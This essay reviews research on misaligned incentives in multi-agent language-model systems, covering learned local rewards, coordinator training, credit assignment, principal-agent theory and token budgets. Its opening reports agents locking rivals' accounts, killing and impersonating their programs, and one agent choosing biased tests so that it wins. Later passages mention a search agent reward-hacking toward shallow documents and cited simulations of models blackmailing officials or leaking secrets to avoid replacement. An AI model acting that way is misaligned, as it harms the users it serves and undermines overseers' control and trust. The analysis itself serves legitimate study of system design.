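Suboptimization is easiest to see when agents share a resource or receive orders that cannot all be carried out. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that repeated their requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Like the herders on the common pasture, each agent slightly improved its own chances by adding to the congestion, which left all of them worse off.

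In another experiment, three copies of the same model had orders to rewrite the same server program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and some disguised their own programs as a rival's. Once they understood that the orders conflicted, only some agents apologized, removed their scripts and asked a human to decide.

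The outcome depended heavily on the model. Across 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater ability did not always help, since the most capable models sometimes locked out their rivals before making peace. In several runs, the copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a contest between their programs. The agent writing in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others gave up their users' instructions.

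## Organizational remedies for language-model agents, 2025 to 2026

A company that wants its divisions to serve its overall goals can change their criteria, charge them for shared resources, pay them for honest reports, tie their rewards to the company's total results or check their work centrally. Each remedy assumes something about the divisions or about what the centre can find out. Whether subagents meet these assumptions depends largely on whether a designer only prompts them or also trains them. A prompted subagent follows written instructions, while training changes the model itself, making behaviour that earned a high reward more likely.

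| Remedy | What it assumes | Whether subagents meet the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria consistent with the whole | Someone can tell how a unit's work affects the whole | Often, if the designer can rerun the system and score the result |
| Charges for shared resources | Units weigh the charge against the value of their work | Only if they know that value and their instructions or training make them compare the two |
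| Payments for truthful reports | Units want the payment | Not if they are only prompted |
| Rewards tied to the total | A unit's reward reflects its own effect on the total | In training, at a considerable cost in computing |
| A central check | The centre can recognize a good joint result | If it has a test that does not depend on the subagents' own judgement |

### A learned criterion for each component

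McKean told analysts to check whether a unit's criterion agrees with the aims of the whole, but he left the check to their judgement. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns such criteria from data for systems in which each component passes its output to later ones. For example, one model might rewrite a question, a search tool fetch documents, and a second model write the answer. The adjustable part of a component can be its prompt, its model's weights, the choice of model, or a number such as how many documents to fetch.

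1. The program runs the system as far as one component and has it produce two different outputs from the same input.
2. It runs the rest of the system from each output and estimates the average final score. The output with the higher average is the better one.
3. It uses many such pairs to train a scoring model for the component, called its local reward, to give the better output the higher score.
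4. It picks a component at random and adjusts it to earn a higher local reward.
5. It tries the adjusted component in the whole system on a small set of cases and keeps the change only if the total score rises.
6. After each accepted change, it collects a few new pairs and refits the local rewards.

In step 3, if the two outputs of a pair receive scores r⁺ (for the better one) and r⁻, training reduces the penalty

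log(1 + e^(r⁻ − r⁺)).

The penalty is 0.69 when the two outputs' scores are equal, 0.13 when the better output scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The goal is local-global alignment, meaning an output with a higher local reward also gives the whole system at least as high an expected score.

Such a criterion would help the hotel subagent in the trip to Rome. A cheap hotel with steps at the door would lose to an accessible one in step 2, as long as the final score counts the wheelchair requirement. The designer would not have to foresee that the hotel's entrance matters.

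Refitting is necessary because the right criterion for one component depends on the others. A vague search question does a lot of harm if the search tool fetches one document, and perhaps none if it fetches ten. Similarly, the air service's best price depended on what the sea service charged.

### Results on five systems

Wu and colleagues built five systems with three to five components each and compared Optimas with several other methods. TextGrad and DSPy rewrite prompts, and hierarchical behaviour cloning has components imitate outputs from successful runs. REINFORCE, which trains models directly on the final score, suited only the shopping system, and LLMSelector, which chooses a model for each component, suited only the medical one.

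| Task | Unoptimized system | Best other method | Optimas | Reported gain | Gain over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Amazon products | 21.2 | 21.9 (REINFORCE) | 24.2 | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Answering medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 (LLMSelector) | 69.1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Searching biomedical records | 40.7 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Answering questions from several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 | 12.4% | 12.4% |
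| Writing programs | 36.7 | 35.7 (TextGrad) | 38.9 | 9.0% | 6.1% |

Optimas's reported gains average 11.92 per cent, but the shopping gain is measured against the unoptimized system, which REINFORCE outperformed, and the programming gain is measured against TextGrad, which the unoptimized system outperformed. Against the best alternative in each row, the average gain is about 10.6 per cent.

Four of the five test sets had only 70 to 100 cases. On the shopping task, Optimas got about 24 of 99 recommendations right, compared with about 21 for the unoptimized system. The method's settings also had erratic effects. When Wu and colleagues tried 3, 5, 7 and 10 candidate prompts per step on the task with several documents, Optimas scored 28, 19, 30 and 24. The individual gains are therefore uncertain, but it is encouraging that Optimas came first on all five tasks with about as many full runs of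 the system as TextGrad and DSPy.

There is better evidence that the learned criteria are the reason. On average, the local rewards ranked 78 per cent of pairs correctly, ranging from 65 per cent on the medical task to 91 per cent on programming. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to score the same kinds of output, was right 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A designer therefore can't count on a general-purpose model to identify which partial results will help the whole system. When Wu and colleagues used less accurate local rewards to adjust a component, the system generally improved less.

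A local reward can be slightly wrong and still useful. In one system, the search tool's local reward was highest with 5 documents, while the system's score was highest with 10. Choosing 5 instead of 10 would have lowered the system's score only from 0.365 to 0.360. But the local reward was also higher with 3 documents than with 2, although the system did worse with 3. The trial in step 5 is meant to catch such errors.

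### Where the guarantee stops

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method converges. If v* is the set of settings it reaches and l is the system's expected score, then

l(v*) ≥ l(vₖ, v*₋ₖ)

for every component k and every setting vₖ it could have, where v*₋ₖ stands for the other components' settings. This is a person-by-person optimum, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the best combination of settings.

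The test Optimas uses to reject harmful changes also rejects the first half of a good joint change. For example, the two units that exchange files in an old format would keep using it. Optimas would try the new format in one unit and reject the change because the score would fall from 5 to 0.

The designer could test joint changes directly, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With five components and ten possible settings for each, there are 50 settings to try one at a time, 1,000 combinations across all pairs of components, and 100,000 for all five together.

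The theorem also assumes that each component has a single best setting given the others, and that raising its local reward is equivalent to raising the system's score. A local reward that misranks a fifth of pairs meets the second assumption only roughly.

### Training the coordinator

Optimas adjusts the components of a system that a designer has already divided into parts. In many agent systems, the coordinator decides how to divide each task. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes training a coordinator by reinforcement learning while its subagents, which were copies of models saved earlier in training, stayed fixed.

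Moonshot kept the subagents fixed because the final result is a poor guide to which of them did well. Some subagents may fail even when the final answer is correct, or do well when it is wrong. Training the coordinator and subagents together can also be unstable. When the subagents are fixed, the coordinator can learn to use their answers as part of its environment. However, this stage of training cannot find improvements that require the coordinator and subagents to change together.

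The coordinator's reward had three parts:

λ₁ × (reward for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result).

The reward for starting subagents guards against what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the coordinator does everything itself instead of learning to delegate. On its own, this reward would encourage spurious parallelism, in which the coordinator starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The reward for finished subtasks discourages that. A coordinator might still earn both rewards by handing out trivial jobs, but Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the final result counted by the end of training.

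Moonshot also measured time in a way that doesn't reward adding useless subagents. Each stage's count is the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If three subagents take 4, 5 and 12 steps and the coordinator takes 1, the stage counts as 13. Adding a fourth subagent with a trivial job leaves the count at 13, while splitting the longest job into two of 6 steps reduces it to 7.

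| Test | Single agent | Team with trained coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (broad information gathering) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the team also reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. These figures come from the company and compare a team with a single agent, not a trained coordinator with an untrained one, so they do not measure the benefit of the training. On BrowseComp, a single agent that cleared old material from its context scored 74.9, so better use of context alone could provide most of the team's gain.

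An outside test, *SwarmBench* (2026), found that Kimi K2.5 was among the models that ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on whether the coordinator avoided idle waiting and repeated work, not on how many subagents it ran.

### Dividing the credit

Designers who want to train subagents have to decide how much credit to give each one for the result. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys methods published up to early May 2026. If all the agents receive the same team reward, one can contribute almost nothing and still receive it. Assigning credit is harder in long tasks. A Kimi K2.5 team can take up to 1,500 steps, and a single score at the end gives little information about any one step.

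Several recent methods try to make the reward more specific. Dr. MAS adjusts the scale of rewards separately for each agent, because a common training method becomes unstable when it scales all agents' rewards the same way. C3 estimates how much a particular message changed the result, which suits teams where most messages matter little but a single warning can save a long project. SHARP uses the Shapley value, an older idea from game theory that measures a member's average contribution across all the orders in which the team could have assembled.

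Suppose a researcher working alone would score 6, a checker alone 2, and both together 10. The researcher adds 6 when counted first and 8 when counted second, so the researcher's Shapley value is the average, 7. The checker's is 3, for a total of 10, the team's score. Difference rewards would be 8 and 4, for a total of 12.

Shapley values add up to exactly the team's score, but they can reward a harmful change. If the researcher adopts a style that scores 9 both alone and with the checker, his Shapley value rises from 7 to 8 while the team's score falls from 10 to 9. His difference reward would fall from 8 to 7. According to Zhang, SHARP also gives agents the team's reward directly, which should reduce this danger. Exact Shapley values also take much more computation, since a team of ten has 1,024 possible subsets to score, while ten difference rewards need only eleven scores.

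Some designers avoid the problem by training one subagent and keeping the model that uses its work fixed. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a search agent whose reward is a fixed model's accuracy with the agent's documents, minus that model's accuracy with documents from a simple search. This is a difference reward with the simple search as the default action.

The survey also describes a clear case of suboptimization in QAgent, another search agent, whose real job was to find documents that a separate model could use to answer correctly. Its designers first rewarded it for answering correctly itself, and it came to favour shallow documents from which it could easily copy an answer. They then rewarded it instead when the separate model, which was kept fixed, answered correctly from the documents it found.

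Among the works in the survey, Zhang found none that explicitly trains agents to decide when to stop, and none that combines credit for agents, messages and the coordinator's decisions. Most academic methods have trained agents on tasks with about a hundred decisions or fewer, and Zhang warns that they may work less well on tasks with thousands.

### Payments for honesty

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that designers should borrow more from economics. Principal-agent theory studies how someone who delegates work, the principal, can get an agent to do it well. It applies when the agent knows things that the principal cannot easily observe and the two have conflicting goals.

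Subagents clearly meet the condition about information. A subagent may have read documents that never reach the coordinator, and its explanation may not match how it reached its answer. A coordinator that read everything would lose much of the benefit of delegating. Rauba and colleagues argue that monitoring will remain costly, and that even full access to a model's internal calculations would not make them understandable. They are replying to critics who expect better technology to solve the problem.

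The paper's evidence of conflicting goals is less directly relevant. It cites simulations in which models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These simulations show that models can act against the people they work for, but not that a subagent looking for hotels usually has its own goal. The paper argues a position and reports no new experiments.

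Its main illustration is a gold miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works. The miner finds either $2,000 or $500 of gold, and working hard raises his chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three. A fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard, so the employer's expected profit is at most $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find is just enough to make him work hard, and it raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

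The bonus works because the miner wants money. A prompted subagent has no income to protect and no use for a bonus. Promising it $100 in its instructions may change what it writes, since it learned from text by people who care about money, but that is an effect of the prompt's wording. The mathematics of the bonus, or of a Groves scheme, does not guarantee that such an agent will be honest.

A designer can make a payment affect an agent's behavior by using it as a reward in training. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) similarly contrasts incentives in a firm, which depend on things such as contracts and the balance of risk and reward, with those in an agent system, which come from a reward function. But Rauba and colleagues argue that training rewards cannot be the whole solution, because they have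 not prevented models from developing self-preservation goals. They also acknowledge that it is unclear what a "contract" with a language model would be. There is therefore no obvious way for payments to influence a prompted subagent.

Payments matter again when agents serve different owners. If a traveller's agent bargains with a hotel's agent, the owners gain or lose money and can instruct their agents accordingly. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on bargaining then applies to the owners, however capable their agents are.

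The paper defines a mechanism as a combination of payments and a rule that restricts what can happen, and the rule carries over better than the payments. For example, a coordinator could reject any hotel without a confirmed step-free entrance, which would work regardless of the hotel subagent's objective. Rauba and colleagues also propose audits that begin when an agent's output looks unusual, and these need no payment either.

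A prompted subagent may also have less reason to lie than a manager, since it has no bonus or career at stake. But its instructions can give it a reason. For example, a subagent told to finish its part no matter what may claim to need more computing power than it does, though a designer can correct this by rewriting the instruction. If designers trained subagents with Groves payments and let them exchange messages, the subagents might learn to exaggerate together, as the participants in Arnold and colleagues' experiment did.

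### Token budgets and internal prices

Subagents compete for computing power much as divisions compete for capital. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tokens as an input to production, a means of payment and a unit of account. Many providers charge by the token, so tokens already have a market price outside the system. The paper suggests future research on token markets and on token budgets that a system can learn. These proposals rest on an analogy with firms and markets and have not been tested.

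Moonshot tested token budgets on a model working alone. It had found that models trained under rigid limits kept cutting their reasoning short even when later allowed more tokens, so it alternated periods with and without a limit. It based the limit for each problem on the length of the model's own correct answers, and applied it only if the model already solved that problem often enough. Output fell by 25 to 30 per cent with little loss of performance. This supports flexible budgets, but the test did not address how to divide a budget among subagents.

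A price on tokens could be more flexible than a quota. Suppose 10,000 tokens cost as much as 4 points of quality are worth. On an ordinary question, a search agent's first three blocks of 10,000 tokens add 9, 6 and 3 points, so it should use two. On a hard question they add 9, 8 and 7, so it should use all three. A price of 4 points per block leads the agent to use the right number of blocks both times, while a quota of two blocks loses a net 3 points on the hard question.

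But the search agent has to predict what each block will add to the final result, which depends on how the other agents use its findings. The designer can estimate this by running the system with different budgets, but could then set different quotas for easy and hard questions instead of a price. The same objection applied to Hirshleifer's rule when the centre had to calculate the right quantity to find the right price. A price is better than quotas only if the subagent can estimate the difficulty of its own part more accurately than the designer can.

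A token price also leaves out any harm that does not increase token use. Recommending a hotel with steps at the entrance uses no more tokens than recommending one without them. If checking the entrance takes an extra search, a hotel subagent that pays for its tokens has a reason to skip the check.

### What designers can do that firms cannot

The designer of an AI system can often run the same case twice and change only one component, which a firm cannot do with a past year and a different sales manager. Optimas ranks outputs this way, and the search agents' difference rewards come from the same kind of comparison. The designer can therefore measure a component's contribution without relying on the component's own report. Groves had to ask divisions what a shared service was worth to them. Rerunning a case works best when the task has no effects outside the computer. A subagent cannot take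 back an email it has sent to a customer, so the designer has to simulate the customer's reply.

Designers can also copy a good subagent exactly and keep it unchanged while they train another. But copies are poor checks on each other because they share weaknesses. Zhang describes how a checking model from the same family as the agents can drift along with them until its scores mean little. One remedy is to base the check on something other than a model's opinion. CriticLean, for example, trains a critic using a program that verifies formal mathematics. Such tests exist for mathematics and much of programming, but not for a consultancy's plan that might harm poor borrowers.

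The messages and actions of language-model agents are also easy to record in full, unlike most company meetings. Someone still has to read the record, and Rauba and colleagues point out that a coordinating model can hold only a limited amount of text and tends to miss things in long documents. Xian and colleagues note that language models do not always act consistently in their assigned roles over long exchanges, which makes those roles less dependable than the ones on a company's organization chart.

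These advantages don't help the designer choose the overall objective, and local-global alignment passes any mistake in the overall score on to the parts. In the system that answered questions from several documents, the learned local reward favoured short answers, and the improved prompt limited their length. This suited the test, which scored how closely each answer matched a reference answer. For users who wanted an explanation, the method would have trained a component to give the wrong kind of answer.

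Full runs also cost money. On the shopping task, Optimas needed the equivalent of 120 runs to train its first local rewards, 100 to refit them and 93 to check changes. Its average across the five tasks was about 710. If each run took 1,500 steps, as a large Kimi K2.5 task can, 710 runs would take more than a million steps. A designer can justify that expense for a system that will answer similar questions thousands of times. For a team working on a single unusual project, the practical remedies are complete instructions, firm limits on what the subagents may do, and a check of the finished work against the original request.
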